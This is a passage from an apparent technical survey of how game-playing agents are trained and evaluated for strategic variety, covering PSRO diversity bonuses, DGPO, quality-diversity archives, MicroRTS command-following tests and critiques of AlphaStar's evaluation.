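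Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) warn in *Policy Space Diversity for Non-Transitive Games* that rewards of this kind can encourage agents to lose deliberately unless researchers tune the rewards carefully. Perez Nieves and colleagues had proved that each agent trained with their bonus widens the range of payoff rows that the group can produce by mixing its members, but Yao and colleagues proved that a wider range is neither necessary nor sufficient for a less exploitable group.

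Their counterexample is a version of rock-paper-scissors in which one player also has an improved form of each move. Improved scissors, for instance, does everything ordinary scissors does and also beats ordinary scissors. That player's group contains ordinary scissors, improved rock and improved paper, and the opponents in the payoff matrix play only rock, paper or an even mixture of the two.

Against those opponents, improved scissors gets the same results as ordinary scissors, so it adds nothing to the range of payoff rows. An agent that plays ordinary rock half the time and improved rock the other half does add a new row. But against an opponent who can play any ordinary move, adding improved scissors raises the group's guaranteed average result from 0.20 to 0.33, while adding the rock mixture leaves it at 0.20. Similarly, a StarCraft agent that can shoot down aircraft may have the same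 payoff row as one that cannot if none of the opponents build aircraft.

A preference for variety can make the search worse. In an earlier method, rectified PSRO, Balduzzi and colleagues train each agent only against opponents that it does not lose to, so that it builds on its strengths. Perez Nieves and colleagues describe a game in which this fails. The game is rock, paper, scissors with a fourth move that scores 0.4 against each of the other three. An agent that plays rock trains against scissors, where rock already scores 1, so it has no reason to try the fourth move. Ordinary PSRO finds the fourth move because that move scores 0.4 against an even mixture of the other three, while rock scores 0.

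The determinant-based bonus has done better in practice than its theory would suggest. Perez Nieves and colleagues tested it on payoff matrices from 28 games, including one for 888 agents from AlphaStar's training. On the AlphaStar matrix, exploitability kept falling towards zero under the bonus with a group of fewer than 50 policies, but levelled off under other methods. Across their experiments, the bonus did at least as well as the existing PSRO methods.

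The AlphaStar test is much easier than learning StarCraft. The computer only had to choose mixtures of agents that DeepMind had already trained, and it could look up how they fared against one another. It didn't have to find a new build order or learn to carry it out.

### Rewarding different actions

Yao and colleagues reward a new agent for choosing different actions from the rest of its group. The agent maximises

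$$u(\pi, \sigma) + \lambda \min_{\pi_k \in \mathcal{H}} \mathbb{E}_{s}\big[\mathrm{KL}(\pi(s)\,\|\,\pi_k(s))\big]$$

Here u is the average result of the new policy π against the opponents' equilibrium mixture σ, and λ sets the strength of the bonus. The set 𝓗 contains every policy that the group can produce by mixing its agents. AlphaStar used the KL divergence to keep an agent near human play, but here it rewards the new agent for differing from the group. Because the formula uses the closest policy in 𝓗, an agent earns no bonus for blending two existing policies.

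Yao and colleagues measure a group by how exploitable its best mixture is. Adding policies to 𝓗 cannot make this worse, since the old mixtures remain available, but it may not reduce exploitability either, because even a policy that loses to everything can extend 𝓗. They also prove that if their method can no longer extend 𝓗, the group already contains an equilibrium, assuming that training finds the exact maximum.

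The method produced less exploitable groups of agents than competing methods on the AlphaStar matrix and in Leduc poker, a simplified game with six cards. In Goofspiel, a bidding game with simultaneous moves, its final agents won 57.8 per cent of games against those from ordinary PSRO. Agents from rectified PSRO won only 38.7 per cent against ordinary PSRO, so whether rewarding diversity helped or hurt in this game depended on the kind of diversity. The best value of λ varied from game to game but was usually above zero.

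Comparing actions is less useful in a long strategy game because most actions are routine. Suppose an agent makes 5,000 decisions in a game. If it differs from the group only in its decision to get a Lair, where the KL divergence is 3, its average divergence is 0.0006. If it instead moves its units slightly differently all game, with a divergence of 0.01 at every decision, its average is about 17 times as high. Later decisions that follow from the Lair would raise the first average, but the agent can reach the second without changing its plan.

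Measuring payoffs avoids this problem, but it can miss a useful strategy whose strengths don't show against any current opponent. *Unifying Behavioral and Response Diversity for Open-ended Learning in Zero-sum Games* therefore uses both kinds of measure, though the agent can still earn the behavioural part of the reward through different movements.

### One network with several ways to play

Skill-discovery methods train one network to play in several ways instead of training a separate network for each. At the start of a game, the system gives the agent a random code, such as 0, 1 or 2. A second network, called a discriminator, predicts the code from the situations the agent gets into. The agent earns a reward when its code is easy to predict, so it learns a recognisable way of playing for each code.

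Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022) developed a method of this kind in *DGPO*. If the agent has code c and reaches situation s, its diversity reward is

$$r = \min_{c' \neq c}\; \log \frac{q(c \mid s)}{q(c \mid s) + q(c' \mid s)}$$

where q is the probability that the discriminator gives to each code. If it cannot tell c from one of the other codes, the reward is log 0.5, or −0.69. If it prefers c by at least 90 to 10 over every other code, the reward is −0.11 or higher.

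The minimum matters when there are more codes than good solutions. With three codes and two solutions, average diversity can be high even if two codes produce the same behaviour, because the third differs. DGPO's reward depends on the most similar pair, so it is still low for those two codes.

Chen and colleagues argue that a system should treat diversity as a constraint rather than only adding it to the game's reward. Good strategies can be so different that small changes to one may never lead to another. When diversity and the game's reward are simply added together, the agent can also sacrifice either one to increase the other.

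DGPO therefore switches rewards on and off. Until the codes are different enough, the agent learns only from the diversity reward. After that, it learns from the game's reward. Once its score reaches a target, it learns from both, so the codes can become more different as long as the score stays above the target. Researchers have to choose the required difference and the target score for each task.

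The approach worked in a simple game called *Spread*, in which agents move to landmarks. One version has four equally good solutions, and DGPO found all of them. An ordinary learner found one, and a method that added the two rewards together found two. In a harder version, DGPO found only one solution without the diversity constraint. Another method that switches between rewards also found every solution in both versions, but more slowly.

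Chen and colleagues also tested DGPO on two StarCraft II battle maps. On one, the agent controls three soldiers against three soldiers run by the game's built-in AI. DGPO learned three ways to fight. With one code, the soldiers advanced and attacked directly. With the other two, they alternated between shooting and retreating, drifting up the map with one code and down it with the other.

A discriminator can easily distinguish upward from downward movement, but retreating upward and retreating downward are the same tactic. All three behaviors are forms of unit control. The soldiers cannot build anything or expand, so the test provides little evidence about whether codes could produce different build orders in a full game.

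*Reward-Adaptive Iterative Discovery* (2026) also uses a constraint, in a system for testing the ice hockey game NHL 26. The system withholds reward for behaviour that earlier agents have already shown. The paper cites evidence that a method that automatically adjusts weights to balance diversity and performance fails to find varied behaviour in complex settings. How well a constraint works may therefore depend on how a system enforces it.

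### Keeping the best agent of each type

Quality-diversity search protects unusual agents by comparing them only with agents that behave similarly. Its standard algorithm, MAP-Elites, divides possible behaviour into cells and stores the best agent found for each one. It repeatedly copies a stored agent, changes the copy at random and tests it. The copy is kept if its cell is empty or if it beats the agent already there.

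For StarCraft, each cell might be defined by the time of the first attack and the share of flying units. In the toy model from the section on trial and error, an ordinary learner neglects the air strategy because that strategy loses at first. In an archive, the air strategy would compete only with other air strategies, so the archive would keep it and go on producing modified copies of it.

The designer's choice of cells determines which differences the archive preserves. *DEI* (2026) applies the method to small programs that fight inside a simulated computer memory. It sorts them into cells by two measures, the share of memory a program touches and the program's length multiplied by how long it survives. The best program in a cell can still be poor, so the researchers judge quality by testing the programs against a separate set written by people.

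Competitive games complicate the method because both an agent's behaviour and its score depend on its opponent. *Adversarial Coevolutionary Illumination with Generational Adversarial MAP-Elites* (Anne, Syrkis and colleagues, 2025) deals with this by improving the two sides in turn. Its method builds an archive for one side against fixed opponents, then uses a varied selection from that archive as opponents for the other side. In a wrestling game and a deck-building game, this produced stronger solutions than improving one side alone, but covered a narrower range of behaviour.

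To avoid choosing cells by hand, they had an image-recognition network compare videos of the games. They also tested the method in a battle game, where armies can count as different if they move in different patterns. As with DGPO's soldiers, these armies may still be using the same strategy.

In January 2026, Anne, Turati and colleagues proposed a more strategic comparison in *Tournament Informed Adversarial Quality Diversity*. Every candidate plays the same set of opponents, and the method groups candidates by which opponents do best against them. Suppose the candidates are cats and the opponents are mice. Three mice score 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 against one cat, and 0.7, 0.4 and 0.2 against another. The mice rank in the same order against both cats, so the cats belong in the same group, however differently they run. A cat that catches the first mouse but lets the third escape most easily would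 belong in a different group.

The researchers tested this in a chase between a cat and a mouse, a chase with two pursuers and two evaders, and *Pong*. The table compares it with the original method, which groups agents by video. The win rate is for each group's best agent. Coverage is the share of challenge types, judged by these rankings, that the group contains.

| Side | Win rate, original | Win rate, new | Coverage, original | Coverage, new |
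|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pong*, left | 53.8% | 59.8% | 54% | 40% |
| *Pong*, right | 57.5% | 64.1% | 44% | 49% |
| Cat | 42.0% | 56.7% | 48% | 58% |
| Mouse | 85.2% | 87.4% | 47% | 62% |
| Pursuers | 37.5% | 48.0% | 54% | 52% |
| Evaders | 90.6% | 91.9% | 49% | 55% |

The best agent improved on all six sides, while coverage rose on four and fell on two. Choosing opponents for the different challenges they pose therefore seems to produce stronger agents, but not always a more varied group.

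### When variety helps an opponent learn

The cat-and-mouse chase also shows how a varied group can share a weakness. In a typical run of the original method, the final group of cats posed nearly half of the different kinds of challenge, yet a single mouse could escape every cat. With the new method, it took two mice to escape them all.

A main agent also learns little from varied opponents if it already beats them all. *L2E* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) therefore makes training opponents difficult as well as different. It first trains an opponent that the learner struggles to exploit, then generates others that play differently. Learners trained this way adapted faster to unfamiliar opponents in two poker games and a small soccer game.

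Perez Nieves and colleagues argue that weak agents may still handle an unusual task well or lead to stronger agents later. An archive preserves such agents, but random changes may improve them too slowly to be useful. In a test on Atari games, *Repulsive Population Policy Gradients for Behaviorally Diverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found that a quality-diversity archive covered a broad range of behaviour, but its policies scored far below those trained by ordinary reinforcement learning.

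The same experiment gives the clearest example of a reward for difference leading to a better strategy. The researchers trained eight policies at once and rewarded them for differing from one another. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, every policy trained independently patrolled near the sea floor, as did every competent one in the archive. In four of five runs with the new method, the best policy stayed just below the surface and outscored all the independently trained ones, which had missed this option. However, *Seaquest* has no opponent that learns to counter a good strategy.

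### A test in a whole strategy game

Most of these experiments use small games, single battles or a payoff matrix for existing agents. The MicroRTS system of Leenders and colleagues comes closer to a full strategy game, because its agent has to gather resources, construct buildings and fight. Its 192 combinations of commands work like the codes in DGPO, except that the designers decided in advance what each one means.

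The system also uses constraints, which set a target success rate of 80 per cent for each command. Training gives more weight to following a command when the agent falls short of the target, and less when it exceeds the target. If a command stays below its target and stops improving, the system temporarily cuts its weight to the minimum so that the agent does not neglect winning to pursue a command it cannot yet carry out.

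Some commands clearly changed how the agent managed its economy. An order to grow raised the average number of new workers in the next 300 time steps from 0.9 to 2.2. The order to go on the offensive and an order to harass the enemy with workers had no clear effect. With the harassment order, the share of workers in the enemy's half of the map went from 10.9 to 8.8 per cent, a difference that could easily be chance.

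Leenders and colleagues compared the complete system with an ordinary agent, so the system's better results against unfamiliar opponents do not show how much the constraints contributed. Their agent earned rewards for following commands and winning, but not for finding a plan the designers had not listed.

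## Measuring how varied an agent's play is

Researchers usually judge how varied an agent's play is by what it builds, because a replay records every unit and building. The simplest measure is a frequency, such as each unit's average count per game or the share of games in which it appears. Han and colleagues compared armies by average unit counts. Their charts show the square roots of these counts, so a bar twice as high stands for four times as many units. This keeps rare units visible next to swarms of Zerglings, but it makes armies look more balanced than they were.

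### From shares to an effective number

Entropy can turn a list of shares into one number:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i, \qquad N = e^{H}$$

Here p_i is the share of unit type i in the army, H is the entropy, and N is the effective number of unit types, which is the number of equally common types that would have the same entropy. If an army is 70 per cent Roaches, 20 per cent Zerglings and 10 per cent Ravagers, the three terms of H are 0.25, 0.32 and 0.23. They add up to 0.80, so N is about 2.2. N would be 3 if the three shares were equal and 1 if the army had only one unit type.

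The result depends on whether the researcher measures shares by number or by cost. An army with 70 units that cost 1 each and 10 that cost 7 each has 1.5 effective units by number but 2 by cost. Cost is usually the better guide to strategy because it shows what the player chose to spend money on.

The formula also works for whole strategies, but rare ones hardly affect the result. An agent that uses a second strategy in one game out of 100 has 1.06 effective strategies. It may play that second strategy very well, so a low number does not prove that the agent can play only one.

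The number of effective openings depends heavily on what counts as a different opening. *RuleSmith* (2026) describes a system that balances a strategy game by having language models play it. In one test, the most common opening appeared in only 15 of 300 games, which implies at least 20 effective openings. But the test counted every action by both sides in the first three turns as part of the opening, so changing a single action makes a new one. *RuleSmith* presents the figures as evidence that the games do not all follow one line, but states that they do not establish that the games cover the possible strategies.

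### What averages hide

Suppose one Zerg agent builds 10 Roaches and 10 Mutalisks in every game. Another builds 20 Roaches in half of its games and 20 Mutalisks in the other half. The first has one strategy and the second has two, but their average armies are identical.

| | Average army | Effective units, all games together | Effective units within a game | Effective armies across games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
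| Mixes both units in every game | 10 Roaches, 10 Mutalisks | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Alternates between them | 10 Roaches, 10 Mutalisks | 2 | 1 | 2 |

The last column is the effective number for all games together divided by the within-game effective number. The within-game number is the entropy of each game's army, averaged across games and then converted into an effective number.

Vinyals and colleagues published the average number of each Protoss unit over the course of AlphaStar's training, scaled to the most common unit. Readers can see from these averages when the exploiters took up a new unit, but not whether they added it to their usual army or built a different army around it.

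### Distances and clusters

Build orders show what came first, which unit counts leave out. AlphaStar's edit distance is one way to compare them, but there are many alternatives. The survey *Measuring Diversity of Game Scenarios* (2024) lists eight, including dynamic time warping, which lines up sequences that unfold at different speeds. This method still treats a plan as similar when it is carried out slightly later, but it can miss the difference between a rush and the same build carried out too late to work as one.

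Another option is the Jaccard distance between two sets A and B:

$$1 - \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|}$$

If one Zerg player uses Zerglings, Roaches, Ravagers and Queens, and another uses Hydralisks instead of Ravagers, they share three of five unit types, so the distance is 1 − 3/5 = 0.4. *RuleSmith* applies this formula to pairs of unit type and board position. Two identical armies that share no positions have the maximum distance of 1, so the measure mostly reflects where the units are.

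Once researchers can measure the distance between build orders, they can group similar ones and treat each group as a strategy. *State Evaluation and Opponent Modelling in Real-Time Strategy Games* (Erickson, 2014) did this with replays of human games of the first StarCraft. Erickson compared build orders by sequence alignment, a technique from bioinformatics, then grouped them by hierarchical clustering, which starts with each build order in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two most similar clusters. Erickson then used the game results to fill a payoff matrix for the clusters.

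Clustering doesn't require an expert to list the strategies beforehand, so the clusters can include strategies that experts overlooked. But the researcher still has to decide when to stop merging clusters. Erickson's matrices have three clusters for games between two Protoss players and four for Protoss against Terran. An agent's play might look varied with dozens of small clusters but fall into a single cluster with only three.

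Clustering can also remove the strategies that matter most for exploration. *Unsupervised Hierarchical Clustering of Build Orders in a Real-Time Strategy Game* proposes merging the smallest cluster with its nearest neighbour first, to get rid of small outlying groups. But a good strategy that few people use also forms a small outlying group, so someone looking for neglected strategies should check the small clusters before merging them.

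### Variety in a group of agents

In *Pick Your Battles*, Garnelo, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021) measured variety in groups of four StarCraft II agents that trained together. All agents played Protoss on one map and started from networks trained to imitate human games. The groups differed in who trained against whom.

The researchers recorded how often each agent built each of the 19 Protoss units late in training. Their diversity score is

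$$\min_{a \neq b}\; \max_u\; \big[\phi_a(u) - \phi_b(u)\big]^2$$

where φ_a(u) is how often agent a builds unit u. For each pair of agents, the formula finds the unit on which they differ most, and the score comes from the most similar pair. If two agents build Void Rays in 90 and 20 per cent of games and differ less on everything else, that pair scores 0.49. A second measure, coverage, is the share of units that the group builds at least 5 per cent of the time on average.

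| Each agent's training opponents | Best agent's average win rate | Coverage | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole group | 47% | 89% | 39% |
| The next agent in a cycle, plus one agent that trains against all | 46% | 74% | 29% |
| The next agent in a cycle | 30% | 74% | 12% |
| Mainly agents that it beats | 43% | 63% | 3% |
| Only itself | 44% | 53% | 0% |

In the last group, the agents trained separately, but the strategies of at least two converged, with each unit built about as often by one agent as by the other. Together, the four agents used only 10 of the 19 units.

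Yet the best of them won 44 per cent of its games against a set of test agents with fixed strategies, only 3 percentage points less than the best agent in the most varied group. The simple cycle produced more variety but a much weaker best agent. Garnelo and colleagues concluded that in StarCraft, unlike in their simpler games, diversity does not translate directly into performance. When the test agents could use their best mixture, every group had an expected win rate of zero, including those with wide coverage.

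Balduzzi and colleagues proposed a measure that leaves out weak agents. Their effective diversity is

$$d = \sum_{i,j} p_i\, p_j \max(\phi_{ij},\, 0)$$

where p_i is agent i's share of the equilibrium mixture and φ_ij is its advantage over agent j. In the game of rush, economy and defence, with advantages in percentage points above an even result, each of the three winning match-ups adds 2.5 points, so d is 7.5. Adding a fourth strategy that loses to all the others changes nothing, because the equilibrium gives it no weight.

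If the group of agents has not discovered defence, rush dominates economy and the effective diversity is zero. It would also be zero if rush were the best strategy in the game. A score of zero could therefore mean either that the agents never found a strategy or that they had good reason to reject it.

### Testing for a response to the opponent

An agent that chooses between two armies at random has the same unit counts and entropy as one that picks the right army for each opponent. Researchers can tell them apart by having each agent play many games against opponents with known strategies and comparing what it builds against each opponent.

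Han and colleagues tested TStarBot-X's main agent in this way. The agent changed its army when it faced exploiters that specialised in a rush, Mutalisks or Lurkers, though hand-written training rules had encouraged two of the changes.

Unit counts can differ between opponents even when the agent isn't responding to them. An agent that always follows the same build order will make fewer advanced units against a rush, because many of those games end before it can build them. Comparing what the agent has built by a fixed time, such as the fifth minute, avoids this problem. Game length is less likely to explain why the agent builds Hydralisks against Mutalisks and extra Overseers against Lurkers, since both units require a Lair.

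The test shows that one policy could keep several learned replies and use them at suitable times, which is more than the unit counts from AlphaStar's games show. But the exploiters came from the league in which the main agent had trained, so the test does not show that the agent could work out a reply to an unfamiliar strategy. The charts also omit how often each reply won.

Scouting an opponent's plan also differs from reacting to an attack. A Zerg player needs a Spire to build Mutalisks. An agent that sees the Spire and starts a Hydralisk den can have its defence ready when the Mutalisks arrive. An agent that waits for the attack must build the den while losing workers. Both agents end the game with many Hydralisks, so their unit counts may look the same.

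The rules in TStarBot-X encouraged the agent both to react to an army that already exists, such as by building a Hydralisk den after seeing an air unit, and to respond to preparations, such as by getting a Lair after seeing the opponent's Lair. Researchers could measure the difference by recording when the agent first sees the evidence, when it starts its reply and when the attack arrives.

A change of plan is easier to observe when the agent chooses from a list. *High-Level Strategy Selection under Partial Observability in StarCraft* (2018) describes a Zerg agent for Brood War that can switch among 25 fixed build orders during a game. Each switch is a recorded decision, so a researcher can check what the agent had seen beforehand. But the build orders are hand-written rules, so we can't infer from their variety what a learning agent would discover.

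### A MicroRTS agent that takes commands

The MicroRTS system of Leenders and colleagues combines a list of plans with a learned policy. A strategist issues commands and an executor moves the units. The 16 commands can form 192 combinations, and each command has a measurable goal and a deadline. For instance, a command for heavy units succeeds if the executor makes at least three new soldiers and at least 75 per cent of them are heavy.

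The strategist, a bandit algorithm, compares a new opponent's buildings, soldiers, number of workers and worker attacks with those of its training opponents. It then weights each combination's estimated win rate by how closely the new opponent resembles each training opponent.

For example, when the researchers held the composition command fixed, ranged armies scored 100 per cent against CoacAI and 63 per cent against another training opponent, which rushes with light units. Light armies scored 73 per cent against CoacAI and 100 per cent against the rushing program. If the evidence suggests an 80 per cent chance that the opponent is CoacAI, ranged units have an expected score of 93 per cent, compared with 78 per cent for light units. If the two opponents are equally likely, light units are better, with an expected score of 87 per cent compared with 82 per cent for ranged units.

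The executor and strategist trained together for 240 million steps. For the first 40 per cent of training, commands came from varied schedules, so the executor trained on combinations that the strategist might not have chosen. The strategist then issued the commands in a growing share of the games, up to 60 per cent.

The researchers froze this system and the ordinary agent they had trained for comparison, which had the same basic network. Each then played 100 games against each of twelve programs on one map. The table gives five of the results, leaving out draws. In the last column, the executor kept one combination of commands for the whole game, which the researchers had picked for each opponent in separate games.

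| Opponent | Met in training | Ordinary agent | With strategist | With fixed commands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAISocketAI, 2023 competition winner | No | 1% | 34% | 47% |
| TMA, 2024 competition winner | Yes | 100% | 95% | 95% |
| Agent released with Gym-μRTS | Yes | 61% | 93% | 90% |
| ObiBotKenobi | No | 55% | 97% | 100% |
| CoacAI | Yes | 98% | 100% | 100% |

The gains against RAISocketAI and ObiBotKenobi, the strongest opponents that neither agent had played before, are far too large to be due to chance in 100 games. The new system also won 97 of 100 games against the ordinary agent.

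The researchers trained only one agent with each method, so these figures compare two agents rather than the methods in general. A hundred games show how well a trained agent plays, but not how much the outcome would change if training were repeated with different random seeds. The ordinary agent's result may be due to an unlucky training run.

The last column shows that the strategist did not do significantly better than fixed commands against any opponent, so Leenders and colleagues attribute the improvement to the executor's training with commands and not to switching during games. The experiment does not isolate which part of that training helped. Unlike the ordinary agent, the executor had extra rewards for following orders and a separate part of the network for choosing soldier types.

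The strategist made one useful change of plan. It began every game by ordering light units, but against CoacAI it switched to ranged units in all 100 games, usually before the executor had built a barracks to train either. This is closer to responding to the opponent's plan than to reacting to losses, although the games had no fog of war and CoacAI was a familiar opponent.

### Commands that succeed without changing anything

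By the end of training, all 16 commands had success rates between 75 and 100 per cent, against a target of 80 per cent. A reader of the training records would conclude that the executor could follow every order.

Leenders and colleagues then tested whether the orders caused the behaviour. They opened each game with the same commands and waited until the executor had a base, a barracks, at least four workers and at least one soldier. At that point, they gave it either a standard set of commands or a set that differed in one order, and compared the two games in a paired intervention test. If the games are identical up to that point, a consistent difference afterwards must come from the changed order.

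| Order | Success rate in training | What the researchers measured | Standard commands | With the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grow the economy | 82% | New workers | 0.91 | 2.23 |
| Build heavy units | 75% | Heavy share of new soldiers | 0% | 100% |
| Build ranged units | 80% | Ranged share of new soldiers | 0% | 100% |
| Go on the offensive | 79% | Army position, from own base (0) to enemy base (1) | 0.469 | 0.463 |
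| Harass with workers | 79% | Share of workers in the enemy's half | 10.9% | 8.8% |

The first three orders worked, and the last two had no detectable effect. The test was precise enough to show that an order to go on the offensive moved the army forward by less than 1 per cent of the distance between the bases, if at all.

Success rates did not reveal this, partly because an order can succeed when the executor would have done the same anyway. The harassment order requires one worker to stay in the enemy's half for a while. Under the standard commands, about a tenth of the workers were already there. In the intervention games, the executor met this goal in 15 of 22 cases without sending more workers forward.

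The success rate also depends on the situation in which an order is given. In test positions with six soldiers, the executor met the goal for an offensive in all eight trials, but its army advanced equally far under every posture command. In the games against CoacAI, which were at an earlier stage, it met the goal in none of eight. A high success rate during training may therefore mean that the order was usually given when it was easy to fulfil.

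The composition orders worked so well partly because the researchers gave the network a separate part that chose the type of soldier from the command alone, and trained that part to match the order. The result shows that the researchers could control the army, but not that the executor had discovered the different armies on its own.

Controlling the army was enough to decide games. Against CoacAI, the executor won all eight games with light units and lost all eight after an order for heavy units. Each pair of games was identical until the commands changed, so the order very likely caused the losses. The other two opponents behave randomly from the start, so only 1 of 67 pairs against them started from matching states, which makes those comparisons weaker evidence.

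Leenders and colleagues recommend using paired interventions, instead of success rates, to judge whether an agent follows its commands. The method could also test whether an agent responds to its opponent. A researcher could save a StarCraft game, make a copy in which the enemy has a Spire instead of a Hydralisk Den, and let the agent continue from both. Repeating this would show whether the Spire changes what the agent builds. Hiding the Spire from the agent's scouts in some copies would show whether the agent needs to see it to respond.

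### More variety, weaker play

The stronger MicroRTS agent played with less variety. It built light units against nearly every opponent, usually placed its first barracks at the same point in the game, and kept its posture command on defence in all 1,200 games. It had 192 command combinations available, but because it almost always used the same posture and worker commands, it mostly chose among the 24 combinations of economy and army commands.

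The ordinary agent's build depended much more on the opponent. It made a mostly ranged army against ObiBotKenobi and the Gym-μRTS agent. Against RAISocketAI and TMA, it made almost no soldiers and attacked with workers. It beat TMA every time this way, usually by destroying its barracks and then its base within the first 425 time steps. With nearly the same attack, it lost 98 of 100 games to RAISocketAI.

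The weaker agent would therefore score higher on a measure of variety across opponents. However, the ordinary agent could be repetitive within a match-up. Its 100 games against TMA followed only six distinct courses.

Ranged armies may have been a poor choice against ObiBotKenobi and the Gym-μRTS agent, since the other system's executor scored only 11 and 25 per cent with them. But the ordinary agent won more than half of its games with mostly ranged armies, perhaps because it controlled them better. We would have to make the ordinary agent build light units to tell whether its choice of army was holding it back.

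The researchers could test this directly for the stronger agent. They held each of the 24 combinations of economy and army commands fixed for 20 games against each of the twelve opponents, 5,760 games in all. The choice mattered a great deal against five opponents, where the worst combination scored between 0 and 50 per cent and the best between 55 and 100 per cent. But nearly the same choice was good against every opponent. The best single combination, growing the economy and building light units, averaged 92.1 per cent. Picking the best combination separately for each opponent raised the average to only 95.4 per cent.

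Even that gain is probably too high, because it comes from picking the highest of several noisy results. The researchers compared 18 combinations, leaving out those that halted worker production. If all 18 really won 90 per cent of games, there would be a 90 per cent chance that at least one won all 20 of its test games. When the researchers chose combinations using half of the games and scored them on the other half, the estimated gain fell to −0.011, with most splits between −0.062 and +0.029.

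This is further evidence that the agent was right to prefer light units on this map, but only compared with the other plans on the designers' list, as this executor carried them out. The twelve opponents also did not learn between games, so none could prepare for an agent that nearly always builds light units.

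## Testing whether unexplored strategies beat the agent

The MicroRTS researchers could check their agent's choice of plan against a list of 192 combinations. Nobody has such a list for StarCraft, and the strategies that would beat an agent may be ones no opponent has tried. Methods of searching for these strategies differ greatly in how much they reveal.

### What a rating leaves out

A rating sums up an agent's results against many opponents in one number. Vinyals and colleagues rated the members of AlphaStar's league with the formula

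$$P(1 \text{ beats } 2) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_1 - r_2)/400}}$$

where r₁ and r₂ are the two agents' ratings. The prediction depends only on the difference between them. In the game of rush, economy and defence, rush has the highest rating because it beats economy so often. The formula therefore predicts that rush also beats defence, although rush loses 70 per cent of those games.

Trained agents show the same problem. In Ananda Kumar's *Exploding Kittens* league, 15 per cent of the possible trios among the top 20 agents beat one another in a circle, so no rating could predict all three results. The agent rated second in the final playoff lost to 11 of its 19 opponents. Its rating came from the other eight, against which it won an average of 65 per cent of games.

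A rating also changes little if only a few test opponents use a successful counter-strategy, and not at all if none do.

### Opponents with fixed strategies

Researchers can test an agent against specific strategies by training opponents to use them. Vinyals and colleagues trained 17 validation agents, each to follow one hand-picked human strategy, such as a cannon rush. They kept these agents out of the league, so AlphaStar's main agents never practised against them.

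The published chart shows how the main agents did against this set during training, but its axis label and caption contradict each other. The axis label is "Validation strategies beaten (%)", so a rising line means AlphaStar improved. The caption defines the line as the share of validation agents that beat the main agents in more than 80 of 160 games, so a rising line would mean AlphaStar got worse. But the caption also describes the rise as a sign of robustness, and the article's text reports that the main agents improved against these opponents. The axis label is therefore almost certainly right, and the caption has the two sides reversed.

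Counting strategies only as beaten or not beaten ignores the margin of each result. If AlphaStar and a validation agent were equally strong, AlphaStar would still win more than 80 of 160 games, and so be counted as beating that agent, about 47 per cent of the time. An agent that narrowly beat 16 of the 17 strategies but lost every game to the last one would score 94 per cent.

The test also keeps specific opponents out of training, rather than specific strategies. AlphaStar's main agents may have practised cannon rushes themselves while following strategies from human games. Good results show that the agents could handle unfamiliar opponents who play strategies that people already use.

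### Cannon rushes in the public games

Huang and colleagues found that AlphaStar lost to Grandmasters' cannon rushes in the public games, even though the validation set included a cannon rush. Liu (2021) studied 90 of the public games and describes one such loss in *Rethinking of AlphaStar*.

A cannon rush depends on hiding a Pylon, a building that powers Cannons, near the enemy base. Liu believes AlphaStar had learned to stop the usual version. In this game, the opponent built two Pylons in a narrow space and put a Cannon between them. AlphaStar sent workers to destroy it, but the workers got separated and didn't destroy it in time.

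These losses are too few to estimate a rate. The final Protoss agent won 11 of its 14 games against Protoss players, the only opponents who can build Photon Cannons, so it lost to cannon rushes at most three times. Estimating a rate would also require knowing how many cannon rushes it stopped.

The losses and the validation results can both be accurate, because a validation agent has already learned particular ways of carrying out its strategy by the time of the test, whereas a person can put a building somewhere else and create a new problem. A stronger test would train several agents separately for each strategy and report the tested agent's lowest win rate against any of them. Huang and colleagues at least published a separate win rate for each of their four fixed strategies, which showed that Stalkers were the main problem.

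Another game in Liu's study shows how hard it can be to explain a loss. AlphaStar, playing Protoss, attacked a Zerg player who defended with Lurkers. Lurkers attack from underground, where Protoss units cannot hit them without a detector such as an Observer. AlphaStar moved its army back and forth for minutes and never built a detector, although it had met the requirements for one.

AlphaStar's imitating network could build every unit, so the agent could probably build an Observer when reinforcement learning began. A researcher could reload the game from before the attack and make the agent build an Observer in one copy, much like the paired interventions in MicroRTS. If the agent then won more often, its mistake was in what it chose to build. If it still lost, it may also have lacked the skill to use the Observer, or the position may already have been unwinnable.

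### Comparing groups of agents

Instead of choosing the test strategies by hand, researchers can compare two whole groups of agents. Relative population performance starts from a payoff matrix P, which contains the win rate of every agent in group A against every agent in group B. The researchers then compute an equilibrium in which each group uses the best mixture of its agents against the other's mixture. Group A's score is

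$$\mathrm{RPP} = p^\top P\, q = \sum_i \sum_j p_i\, P_{ij}\, q_j$$

where p_i is the share of games in which A uses its agent i, and q_j is the same for B's agent j.

Suppose group A has one agent that rushes and one that plays for economy, and group B has one that rushes and one that defends. Group A's win rates come from the three-strategy game.

| | B rushes | B defends |
|---|---|---|
| A rushes | 50% | 30% |
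| A plays for economy | 10% | 70% |

If A rushes in a share p of its games, it wins 10 + 40p per cent against B's rusher and 70 − 40p per cent against B's defender. A's guaranteed win rate is highest when these are equal, at p = 0.75, where both are 40 per cent. By the same method, B should rush in half of its games. A therefore scores 40 per cent and B scores 60.

Adding nine copies of the defender to group B raises A's average win rate over all pairings from 40 to 48 per cent, even though none of A's agents has improved. A's relative population performance stays at 40 per cent because the ten defenders share the weight that the original had. If A instead gains a defender of its own, which is a useful new strategy for the group, its relative population performance rises to 55 per cent.

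But this comparison cannot reveal a weakness that both groups share. If each group contains only a rusher and an economic player, both groups always rush and score 50 per cent, although a defender would beat either of them in 70 per cent of games. If group A's agents controlled their units better, group A could score well above 50 per cent and still lose to a defender. ROA-Star's score of 0.78 against the rebuilt AlphaStar league has the same limit, because a strategy missing from both leagues could not affect it.

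A group's score can also come from exploiters that nobody intends to use. Han and colleagues therefore calculated the measure for main agents alone as well as for whole leagues. If a group contains only one agent, its score is that agent's lowest win rate against any member of the other group, because the other group can always pick the member that agent does worst against.

### What the equilibrium says about cycling

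Older agents had little weight in the equilibrium within AlphaStar's own league, and Vinyals and colleagues took this as evidence that training did not cycle or regress. The low weights are evidence against one kind of cycling, in which an agent goes from rush to defence to economy without getting better at any of them. If that had happened, the agent's old versions would be as useful as its new ones.

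Now suppose the agent still cycles, but each version controls its units slightly better than the last. The newest rusher does better than every earlier rusher against all opponents, and the same is true of the other two strategies. The equilibrium then puts all its weight on the last three versions, even though the agent is still cycling.

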